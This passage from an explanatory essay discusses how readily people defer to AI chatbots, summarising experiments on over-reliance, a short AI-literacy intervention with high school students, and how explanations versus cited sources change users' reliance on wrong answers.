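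Human experts can share mistakes too. Two physicians may have learned from the same textbook, for example. But a second physician can examine the patient again and find something the first missed. A second chatbot normally has only what the user typed, including any detail the user got wrong. For a more independent check, the user can consult a source that gets its information another way, such as a measurement, an official record or a person who has seen the problem.

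### How readily people defer

All of this assumes that users adjust their trust to the question, and experiments suggest that many don't. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no assistant, those who had one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The drop implies that many of those who followed a wrong answer could have solved the problem themselves.

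In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested whether explaining how chatbots work, as Karpathy did, makes people less likely to accept wrong answers. High school students solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, some of the students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. Overall, students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1 percent of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions.

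The experiment used only one short text and one kind of puzzle, and a longer course might work better. But its result makes sense, because an explanation of how a chatbot is trained applies equally to its right and wrong answers. It gives readers a reason to trust all the answers a little less, but doesn't help them identify the wrong ones. Telling users that they are asking the average data labeler could have the same effect.

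Information about the particular answer seems more useful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with help from a language model, and varied what came with its answers. When the model added an explanation, people relied on its answers more, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on its wrong answers when it gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Unlike an explanation, which is more fluent text from the same model, a source gives the user something outside the model to check.
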